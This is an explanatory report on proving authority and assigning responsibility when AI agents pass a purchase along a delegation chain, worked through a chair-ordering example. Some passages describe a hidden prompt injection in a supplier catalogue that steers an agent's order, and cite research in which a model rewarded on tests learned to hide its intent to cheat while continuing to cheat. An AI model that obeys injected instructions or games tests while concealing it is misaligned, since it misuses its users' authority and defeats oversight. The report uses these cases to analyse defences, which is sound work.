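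Under this design, an investigator may name a responsible firm or person only if independent witnesses in separately controlled systems support the finding. Each organisation continuously publishes hashes of its log and discloses the contents only under legal process. Before the agents start work, whoever deploys them must publish a signed list of the channels the witnesses do and don't cover. If the purchasing agent's correction is missing later, a judge can see whether it was sent on a channel that nobody had promised to record. So far this is only a design, and Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether the witnesses would be affordable at full scale.

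Nian and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved: how several firms that each hold part of a trail can reach a joint verdict without giving anyone the whole trail. For a single furniture order, a simpler arrangement could be enough. The shop, the sourcing firm and the supplier could agree to send all instructions, corrections and orders through one outside gateway, and not to act on any message that arrives another way. They would have to agree before trading because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing a log later can't show that it was unaltered before it was signed.

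## Proving on whose authority an agent acted

Suppose the three firms had sent every message through an outside gateway whose log nobody disputes. The log shows an instruction for 50 chairs from the purchasing agent and then an order for 500 from the sourcing agent. The supplier can prove that the sourcing firm's key signed the order. It can also prove that the sourcing agent placed it, because the model provider's copy of the agent's reply contains the order. But neither proof shows that the shop owner authorised anyone to spend £20,000.

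Each of these three claims can be true without the others, though people often treat them as one. If a thief used the key, the order would be signed with it, but the agent wouldn't have placed the order. If the owner had approved 500 chairs by telephone, she would have authorised the order even though no log recorded her approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the requester may do it. The paper argues that every important action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. It found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

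### Agents that borrow a person's login

The easiest way for an owner to give an agent authority is to share her password with it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned NIST that the agent's actions then look like hers in every audit log. Investigators can't tell which of them was responsible. The foundation's members report that private equity firms have given AI assistants access to their document and email systems this way.

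NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes the same problem with agents that run on a person's computer under that person's account. Long-lived API keys, secret codes that online services accept instead of a login, aren't much better. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, so it doesn't prove who made a request.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this practice impersonation and recommends delegation instead, where the credential names both the user and the agent.

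### Naming each agent in a token

OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, works with tokens. A token is a credential that a program presents instead of a password, and an authorisation server issues it. An extension called token exchange, RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another when a job changes hands. In the chair order, it could work like this:

1. The owner tells the shop's authorisation server that the purchasing agent may order for her. The server issues a token that names them both.
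2. The purchasing agent gives this token to the sourcing agent along with the job.
3. The sourcing agent exchanges it for a new token, which it shows to the supplier.

The new token might contain the following:

```
{
  "sub": "shop-owner",
  "scope": "place_order",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sourcing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" (for "actor") identifies the agent that is acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. If the supplier logs this token, it has a record of the whole delegation chain.

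*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, May 2026) notes that the earlier actors in such a token are "informational only". The standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain from one exchange to the next. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up posted to a mailing list, explains how an attacker with two genuine tokens could combine their steps into a chain that never existed. The server normally signs the token as a whole, but unless each step also has its own signature, the supplier can't verify that the purchasing agent passed the job to the sourcing agent.

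The June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues defines six ways to record the chain, which differ in how much they disclose and whether anyone can verify the chain. The draft is an individual proposal, like the receipt formats described earlier. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual proposal, points out that OAuth also lacks a consistent way across its token types to represent delegated actors or to classify them, for example as people or programs.

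Another weakness of the token above is that "place_order" covers an order of any size. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can add details such as a £2,000 maximum, but the supplier still has to check them.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposed building on OAuth and OpenID so that an outsider can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed that agent to do. For the chair order, the third token matters most because it would contain the owner's limit.

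### Credentials that can only get narrower

With token exchange, the authorisation server decides whether a new token keeps the old token's limits. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, use cryptography to preserve those limits. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions before passing it on, but nobody can remove existing ones.

Suppose the shop's bank issues a macaroon for payments from the shop's account. The toy hash function that divides by 97 shows how it works:

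1. The bank's secret key is 58 and the account number is 604. The bank hashes 58604, gets the code 16, and gives it to the owner.
2. The owner adds a limit of £2,000. She hashes 16 2000 and gets 10. She gives the purchasing agent the account number, the limit and the code 10, but not the code 16.
3. The purchasing agent adds a deadline of 18:00. It hashes 10 1800 and gets 47. It gives the sourcing agent the account number, both restrictions and the code 47, but not the code 10.
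4. When the sourcing agent asks for a payment, the bank repeats the calculation from its secret key. It pays only if the result is 47 and the payment meets both restrictions.

If the sourcing agent changes the limit to £20,000, the bank calculates 16, then 3, then 81, and rejects the macaroon. To calculate 81 itself, the agent would need the code 16, and it couldn't work backwards from 47 to 16 if these were real authentication codes.

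Like other authentication codes, a macaroon can't serve as proof to an outsider, and it doesn't identify who added each restriction. Newer designs such as Biscuit and UCAN use digital signatures instead. With UCAN, each party signs the grant it passes on and names the recipient, so the credential is also a record of who gave authority to whom.

### The £2,000 limit after two hand-overs

The owner's choice of credential determines both what the sourcing agent can spend and what the bank's log can prove:

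| Step | Macaroon | Shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to purchasing agent | Permission to pay up to £2,000 | Her username and password |
| Purchasing agent to sourcing agent | The same limit, with a deadline of 18:00 | The same username and password |
| Sourcing agent tries to pay £20,000 | The bank refuses | The bank pays, because the account's own limit is £50,000 |
| Entry in the bank's log | Refused: £20,000 requested, limit £2,000 | Paid: £20,000, user "shop-owner" |
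| What remains unclear | Why the agent asked for £20,000 | Whether the owner, either agent or a thief made the payment |

The shared account is worse for the owner than having no record, because the log wrongly records her as the person who paid.

The macaroon also doesn't limit total spending, so ten payments of £2,000 would each pass the check and add up to £20,000. The bank has to keep a running total to prevent this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit, then issues a credential that works only once. The protocol does both in a single step, so two simultaneous requests can't use the same remaining £2,000.

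### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar ideas to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay for. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods. The firm that supplies the user's payment details, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network check the Payment Mandate, which covers the money.

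The merchant first signs the finished order. Both mandates then include a hash of that order, so nobody can attach them to a different one. What the user signs depends on whether she is there to approve the order:

| | Owner present | Owner absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | The finished order: 50 chairs for £2,000 | A set of limits, such as chairs only and at most £2,000 |
| What she signs | Closed mandates for that exact order | Open mandates containing the limits and her agent's public key |
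| Who signs the closed mandates | The owner | Her agent |
| What the verifiers check | Her signature and the order's hash | Both signatures, the hash and the relevant limits |
| What a dispute would turn on | Whether she approved the order, and what the screen showed her | Whether the order met the limits, and whether the limits expressed what she wanted |

The user approves an order on what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen that must be controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. This stops the agent from showing her one order and getting her signature on another. However, AP2 also lets verifiers accept a signature from a trusted agent provider instead of the user's own. A mandate signed this way proves only that the provider vouched for her approval. If she denies giving it, the outcome of the dispute depends on the provider's records.

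The merchant can keep the Checkout Mandate and the signed receipt it returned. The payment firms can keep the Payment Mandate and its receipt, and the shopping agent can keep all four documents. In a dispute, a checker recalculates the hash of the merchant's order, confirms that both mandates refer to it, matches each receipt to its mandate, and checks the limits again. But AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep these documents, how to retrieve them, or how to resolve the dispute.

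If the owner had signed open mandates with a £2,000 limit, the order for £20,000 would have failed the check. A supplier that shipped the chairs anyway couldn't claim that she had authorised the purchase. But if the mandates had limited only the total, an order for 500 flimsy chairs at £4 each would have passed.

AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, as the purchasing agent does in the chair order. The shop could avoid this by having the sourcing agent find the chairs and the purchasing agent place the order itself.

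Reuse of mandates is another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule relies on the agent to obey it, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2 for this reason.

Other schemes cover different parts of the problem. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-evident record. The consumer first confirms their intent with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users give and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises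 the evidence of it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. This would help the supplier prove which agent placed the order, but the supplier would need evidence of the owner's consent to prove that she approved £20,000. The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout.

### How far mandates have got

More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version used separate mandates for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. In April 2026, Google announced a new version that supports payments made while the user is absent (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

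On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent as starting points for common specifications. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how users delegate actions to agents. According to AP2's website, standardisation is continuing in these groups, so merchants who adopt version 0.2 will probably face changes.

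EMVCo, the card industry's shared technical body, has also released a draft framework for agent payments and invited comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely share today. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their protocols compatible, McConvey (2026) reported in September in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.

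Agents are already shopping. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live agent transactions in July, and that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. These reports don't show how many of the purchases had a signed mandate.

### What NIST asked

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds and documents working examples of security systems for other organisations to copy. In February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible project on agents, and invited comments until 2 April.

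The paper asks two questions about audit and non-repudiation. The first is how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". The second is how to make an agent's actions non-repudiable and tie them back to a human's authorisation. This is harder, because the sourcing firm could hash and sign its whole log without showing that the owner approved anything. The paper also asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf.

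Booth and colleagues limited the initial project to agents inside organisations, where they are easier to control. They left out external agents from untrusted sources. The project could therefore help the shop manage its own purchasing agent, but it wouldn't cover how the supplier could check a stranger's sourcing agent.

Drawing on the public comments, NIST concluded in the August blog post that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to whoever operates them, and that existing standards such as OAuth can support many uses. It considered consumer agents harder, because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. In September, NIST finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series in October.

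By mid-November, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page linked to a summary of the comments on a new resource hub. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) The centre was still asking for comments, but on a rolling basis instead of in fixed periods. It plans to produce a practice guide with a worked implementation, which would be the first real test of its answers.

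### What a valid grant leaves open

If the owner signs an instruction for "about 50 decent chairs, good value", someone still has to translate it into exact limits. South and colleagues propose converting permissions written in ordinary language into rules that auditors can check. Under AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandates, and the user approves them.

The agent can still make a mistake when it translates the owner's instruction into the mandate. If it drafts a limit of 500 chairs and she signs without noticing the extra zero, the mandate permits the order she didn't want. The shop should therefore keep her original instruction with the mandate. Together they would show that the error was in the agent's draft, but the supplier, which saw only the mandate, could still argue that it was entitled to rely on it.

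Asking the owner to approve each step is not reliable either. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login requests that they eventually approve one without thinking, and warns that habitual approval undermines the non-repudiation it was supposed to provide. A fingerprint check would prove that the owner was there, but not that she had read the number of chairs. She is more likely to read a request if she gets few of them, so the shop could reserve approvals for large or unusual orders. NIST also mentions that AI companies are developing "flight plans", which let a person approve a planned set of actions at once.

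The hardest case is prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains instructions that change what it does. Suppose the supplier's online catalogue contains a hidden instruction for agents to choose its premium chair at £50. The sourcing agent follows the instruction and orders 40 premium chairs for £2,000. The credential is valid, the total is within the limit, and every signature is genuine, but the owner wanted 50 chairs at £40.

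Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, because the agent uses the user's authority to act on text from an untrusted source. They recommend checking, whenever an agent calls a tool, whether the delegation chain permits the action and whether the content that prompted it came from a source with the authority to request it. An order prompted by the supplier's website would pass the first check, because the sourcing agent has permission to order from the site, but fail the second, because the website has no authority to tell the agent what to order.

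A credential contains only what the delegation check needs. To apply the other check later, the owner would need a record of the catalogue page as the agent read it, including the hidden text. The supplier could change the page the next day, so the best evidence would be the model provider's copy of the prompt.

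## What a record shows about responsibility along a delegation chain

Even when the logs are complete and true, and nobody disputes who had authority to do what, somebody still has to read them and work out whose mistake led to the 500 chairs. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and since 2025 they have measured how well language models do it.

### How often models find the mistake

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions using tools such as web browsers. Three experts spent 84 hours marking which agent was responsible for each failure and which step was decisive, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

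The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and a different method was best at finding the decisive step, at 14.2%. GPT-4o was better at identifying the agent when it read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when it read one step at a time. In the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the decisive step less often than random guessing, which was right 19% of the time. In logs of more than 90 steps, every method almost always picked the wrong step.

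Scores have risen considerably since then. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures with known causes. They established the causes by planting errors in some successful runs and by correcting failed runs one step after another until they succeeded. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer general-purpose models.

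| Reader | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| AgenTracer | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The set-ups differed somewhat, and the percentages in the last two rows are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. Even so, the newer models are clearly better, though they still miss the decisive step in about half of the short logs and nearly two thirds of the long ones.

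A model can score well on failure attribution benchmarks without identifying what caused the failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always guessing the first step, or always guessing the last, does well on every benchmark it examined. Always choosing the last step was right for 88% of one small agent's failures in airline customer service and 96% of its failures in retail customer service.

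A larger successor, Who&When Pro, has more reliable answers. Its makers put one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent cases because models already score close to the maximum on them. Failures with several agents are harder for models, and disputes along a delegation chain involve this kind of failure.

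### What the reader can see, and whom the rules blame

The logs in Who&When show what each agent produced but not what it received. In the chair order, a reader would see the sourcing agent's order for 500 but not the message that prompted it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They collected 220 failures with full inputs and settings. Their best method for reading logs identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30% with this information, compared with 54% and 17% without it. Letting the method re-run parts of the system raised its score for steps to 33%.

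The two benchmarks also define the right answer differently, so a reader who fully understands the chair order could still get one of them wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent should have checked the sourcing agent's order before it went to the supplier, but didn't. In Who&When, the right answer is the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake, which is the sourcing agent. Chen and colleagues treat an error as recoverable as long as another agent still has the job of catching it, so their answer is the purchasing agent.

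Experts also disagree. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers before they discussed them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps several expert opinions on each failure, because reasonable people may have different correct ways of doing the task in mind. Keeping several opinions seems a better model of a commercial dispute than choosing a single official answer.

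### Running the agent again from each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where coding agents lost their chance of success, instead of asking an expert. They restored a failed run to an earlier step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. A large drop in the success rate between two steps suggests that the run went wrong between them.

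Suppose the sourcing agent gets this kind of order right in 80% of runs. After it misreads the quantity, its success rate falls to 20%, and after it sends the order with that mistake, the rate falls to 0%. The misreading then accounts for 60 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 75% of the loss, and sending the order accounts for 25%. On a failed run, these shares always add up to 100%.

The researchers restarted 47 failed runs by one agent an average of 331 times each. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same runs and gave 188 answers about where each had first gone wrong. Only seven answers named the step with the largest drop. Of 95 blamed steps that the researchers tested directly, 64 showed no drop. The two newest models also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs.

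Many runs deteriorated gradually, so their largest drop was only one of several. The researchers had confirmed the position of the largest drop with their full number of restarts in just 13 of the 47 runs. The method compares an agent only with its own usual behaviour. If the sourcing agent misreads every order, its chance of success is zero from the start and no step shows a drop. The fault then lies with whoever built or chose the agent, and the method can't reveal that.

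Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't show whether an event caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want researchers who blame an earlier event to continue the run from the same point with only that event changed. They also show that this test can mislead if the saved state is incomplete. They restored saved copies of 24 states from a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. In all 24, the restored copies behaved identically to one another. But they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved copies left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. If the sourcing firm re-runs its agent five times and gets the same result each time, all five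 runs may still differ from the original, so it should also compare an unchanged re-run with the original.

### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Most of these tests identify one culprit, but the chair order may have two. If the sourcing agent had written 50, or the purchasing agent had made its check, the owner would have received 50 chairs. Each failure passes the ordinary "but for" test of causation because the harm wouldn't have happened without it.

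The "but for" test gives the wrong result when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose the shop has two purchasing agents, and each orders 500 chairs without knowing about the other. Either order alone would overfill the storeroom, so the owner has to rent a warehouse. She would still need the warehouse if only one of the orders had been placed, so the test wrongly implies that neither order caused the rental.

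Theories of actual causation, especially the one that Halpern and Pearl developed, solve this by allowing other facts to change first. If we cancel the second order, the rental depends entirely on the first, so the first is a cause after all. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the number of such changes into a degree of responsibility:

`degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)`

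Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

| Event | Changes needed (k) | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| The sourcing agent's misreading | 0 | 1 |
| The purchasing agent's missed check | 0 | 1 |
| Either of the two orders that filled the storeroom | 1 | 1/2 |
| One vote in an election won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

The election example comes from Chockler and Halpern. If five of the other ten voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive.

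The degrees in the chair order add up to 2, so the owner can't treat them as shares of the £20,000 loss. If the supplier had also failed in a duty to query large orders, its omission would get a degree of 1 and the other two would stay at 1. If five agents pass the same wrong number down a chain and any one of them could have stopped it, all five get 1. Extra causes lower the degree only when they make one another unnecessary. A third order for 500 chairs would reduce each order's responsibility for the warehouse from 1/2 to 1/3, even though nobody had behaved any better.

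The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does divide responsibility into shares. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. In both the chair order and the warehouse case, it gives each of the two causes one half. These shares would be useful for splitting a bill, but they don't show whether either party could have prevented the harm alone.

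The degree of responsibility also doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer left out the check after tests showed that the sourcing agent got one order in ten wrong. The developer's degree of responsibility for leaving it out would be 1 if an order was wrong and 0 if it was right, so the degree of blame is 0.1. To calculate this, an investigator needs the developer's test results, which an action log doesn't normally contain.

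### Audita: from a signed record to a verdict

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies these degrees to a tamper-evident record. Each message in the system contains its author's name, its content, its intended effect, a signature, and the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on. These hashes serve as citations and are the most useful addition. When the sourcing agent signs an order that cites the purchasing agent's instruction, it commits itself to an account of why it placed the order, so an investigator doesn't have to guess its reason from the timing.

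The system collects the messages in Merkle trees and publishes the roots. After an accident, it works as follows:

1. **Outcome.** The investigator states the harm exactly, for example "the shop owes more than £2,000 for chairs". The software follows the citations back from the events that made this true.
2. **Production gate.** It discards every message whose effect never reached the outcome. If another agent also ordered 500 chairs, but from a supplier that had closed down, that order drops out here.
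3. **Grading.** It calculates a degree of responsibility for each remaining cause. A required action that nobody took, such as the purchasing agent's check, can also be a cause.
4. **Replay.** It re-runs the events without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
5. **Duty and breach.** It compares each party's conduct with the duties registered for it. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and was also a cause of the harm.

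For the chair order, the verdict might be:

| Party | Registered duty | Breach? | Degree | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing agent | Order the quantity instructed | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Purchasing agent | Check each order before it goes out | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Sales agent | Accept validly signed orders | No | 1 | Involved, but not culpable |
| Agent that wrote to the closed supplier | Order the quantity instructed | Yes | 0 | In breach, but not a cause |

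Naming a single culprit would leave out most of this information. It is particularly useful to distinguish the sales agent, which helped cause the loss but did nothing wrong, from the agent in the last row, whose wrongdoing caused no loss.

### What Du and Chen prove

Their guarantees depend on three assumptions. First, the parties must be able to re-run the system exactly. Hosted language models often don't allow this, and replay then gives only statistical evidence. Second, all influence between the parties must pass through the recorded channel. A hidden instruction on the supplier's website would violate this. Third, nobody can have stolen a signing key, though the sourcing firm might claim that someone did.

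The first four theorems are, in plain words:

1. A party whose own signed conduct met its duties is never found culpable, even if others with valid keys conspire against it.
2. Suppose conspirators depart from their declared normal behaviour in order to make an innocent party a cause of the harm. Replay can then identify a set of departures that made the difference, and the system can grade the conspirators' responsibility for them.
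3. Destroying evidence can't silently clear a guilty party. The verdict becomes less certain, and it lists the missing entries and their authors.
4. If parties that follow their duties can still make honest mistakes, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm.

The conspiracy in the first two theorems would not be hard to carry out. The sourcing firm could program its agent to order 500 chairs whenever it receives an instruction from this particular shop. The shop's proper instruction would then be a genuine cause of the loss, with a degree of 1. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents with attacks like this. The innocent party's degree rose to 1 every time, but the system never found that party culpable. Du and Chen acknowledge that the first theorem holds by construction, because a verdict of culpability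 requires a breach in the party's own messages. The theorem is still useful in practice because it means that no party can be found culpable only for having caused a loss.

The warehouse case illustrates the third theorem. If somebody deletes one of the two orders from the record, the remaining order might have been the only cause. The system then reports the remaining order's degree of responsibility as a range from 1/2 to 1 and names the author of the missing order.

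### How much the tests prove

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones, with zero as a perfect score.

| Method | Responsibility error |
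|---|---|
| A language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one event at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without them | 0.159 |

This comparison favours Audita because the ground truth was calculated with the same rules about degrees and duties that Audita uses. In 138 of the 145 incidents where the team failed, the correct answer was that a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. The judge could name only one agent, so it was bound to lose points on these incidents however well it interpreted the log. The judge was also Qwen2.5-72B, which is far behind current models. The experiment shows that Audita accurately calculates responsibility as it defines it, but not that a court or the parties would accept that definition.

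A check on Who&When supports this reading. Its logs can't be re-run, so Du and Chen had to leave out replay and signatures. This reduced version named the right agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for judges using the same model. But in 59% of those logs, an agent with a supervising role had stayed silent during the decisive error, and the benchmark's label named a different agent. Missed checks are evidently common, and labels that name a single culprit rarely include them.

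The second test used simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. Audita recovered the planted responsibility exactly, again by its own definition. The more persuasive result came from 300 accidents caused by an outside event, for which no party was responsible. Audita assigned no responsibility in these cases, but the model judges named a culprit every time, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. Together with the mistakes that Shen and colleagues' judges found in successful runs, this is a good reason not to treat a model's naming of a culprit as evidence that anyone was at fault.

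Du and Chen also changed only the standard of duty while keeping the facts of each case the same, and the verdict on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. In the chair order, the sales agent would become culpable if its registered duty were to query any order ten times larger than usual. The record is identical under both standards, so somebody has to choose a standard before the record can show who was at fault.

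The calculation also slows as the number of possible causes grows. Each extra cause roughly doubled the time, from about a second with eight causes to about a minute with 14. This is manageable for one furniture order, but a dispute over a month of trading between hundreds of agents would have to be divided up first.

### Telephone calls, honest mistakes and motives

Some facts that matter for responsibility are never recorded. If an employee of the sourcing firm phoned the supplier and agreed to round up small orders, every recorded message could be accurate and the call would still be missing. Du and Chen measured this problem by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the recorded channel. Audita then missed some of the responsibility (0.157 on their scale), but it never assigned anyone too much. Such a system can therefore clear a party only on the recorded evidence.

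Whether an agent is culpable for an honest mistake depends on how its duty is defined. Suppose the purchasing agent's instruction was a poor scan in which "50.0" looked like "500". The sourcing agent followed every required step, read the number as 500 and placed the order. If its duty was to follow a set procedure, it met the duty, and Audita would report that it was involved but not culpable. If its duty was to get the number right, it failed. By the fourth theorem, no analysis of the record can avoid the choice between these duties. Du and Chen prefer the rule under which careful conduct isn't a breach, as in the law of negligence. The owner may reasonably prefer the stricter rule, because she hired the firm to order 50 chairs.

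Intent is even harder to establish, because the same messages could come from an honest misreading or from a firm that had set up its agent to inflate orders. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can log it, so an investigator may look there for a motive. A logged line such as "the supplier pays us commission on orders over 400 chairs" is valuable because the owner can ask for the commission agreement to check the claim.

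Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. They therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

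Anyone who offers an agent's reasoning as evidence should therefore find out from the model's developer whether training rewarded or penalised what the reasoning contained. Even faithful reasoning would describe the agent's motive, not the firm's. To show that the sourcing firm meant to inflate orders, the owner would need evidence about people, such as the instructions they gave the agent, the settings they changed, or emails about the commission.

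### Many hands

A complete record may also reveal so many contributors that nobody seems responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, writing about government decisions to which many officials contribute. Several people likewise contributed to the chair order. The owner chose to use an agent, one developer left out a check, another chose a cheaper model, and a manager at the supplier turned off the warning about large orders.

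Thompson argued for judging each person by their own contribution and by whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, which ignores what that person could have known or changed. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because that lets individuals avoid responsibility.

Signed records make this more practical because they separate the contributions. Nian and colleagues add that when harm comes from joint behaviour, an auditor needs the whole network of interactions instead of a single chain. Degrees of responsibility also partly address Thompson's worry. If every contribution was necessary, each keeps a degree of 1 however many people were involved, so the manager at the supplier can't excuse himself by pointing to three other mistakes. But this doesn't help when each person made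 a reasonable decision and only the combination was harmful, because the record would then show several causes and no breach.

### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, made the more radical argument that in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could control it and foresee what it would do. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict it. Applied to the chair order, the argument would be that the sourcing firm couldn't have foreseen this particular misreading, and that we can't sensibly blame the agent.

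One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing the exact outcome. The sourcing firm may not have known that its agent would read 50 as 500 on 1 December, but it knew that language models misread numbers. It could have set a limit or asked for confirmation. This reply seems right for most commercial agents, whose general weaknesses are well known. It is less convincing when an agent fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

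*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) instead divides the problem into separate gaps, including one in blaming people for harm and another in getting officials to explain it publicly. A good record can help close a gap in explanation because it lets a firm say what its agent did and why the safeguards failed. It can help with blame only if somebody was at fault, and otherwise it will just make clearer that nobody was.

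### Blame for the nearest person

Where responsibility is unclear, it may fall on whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash, except that the person protects the technology and its makers rather than the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots. Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take control in a confusing emergency.

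The shop owner could easily end up in this position. If the purchasing agent sends her 80 approval requests a day and she taps "approve" on the order for 500 chairs, the log would contain her name, the time and her signature, but it wouldn't mention the developer who designed the approval screen. A fully accurate record can still draw attention to the wrong person, because it covers the moment of action better than the months of design before it.

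The person nearest to the controls is sometimes at fault. An owner who received one clear request, was shown "500 chairs, £20,000" and approved it without reading has a weak excuse. To show whether an owner had a fair chance to review a request, the log needs to record what the screen showed, how many other requests she had received that day, and how long she had to answer.

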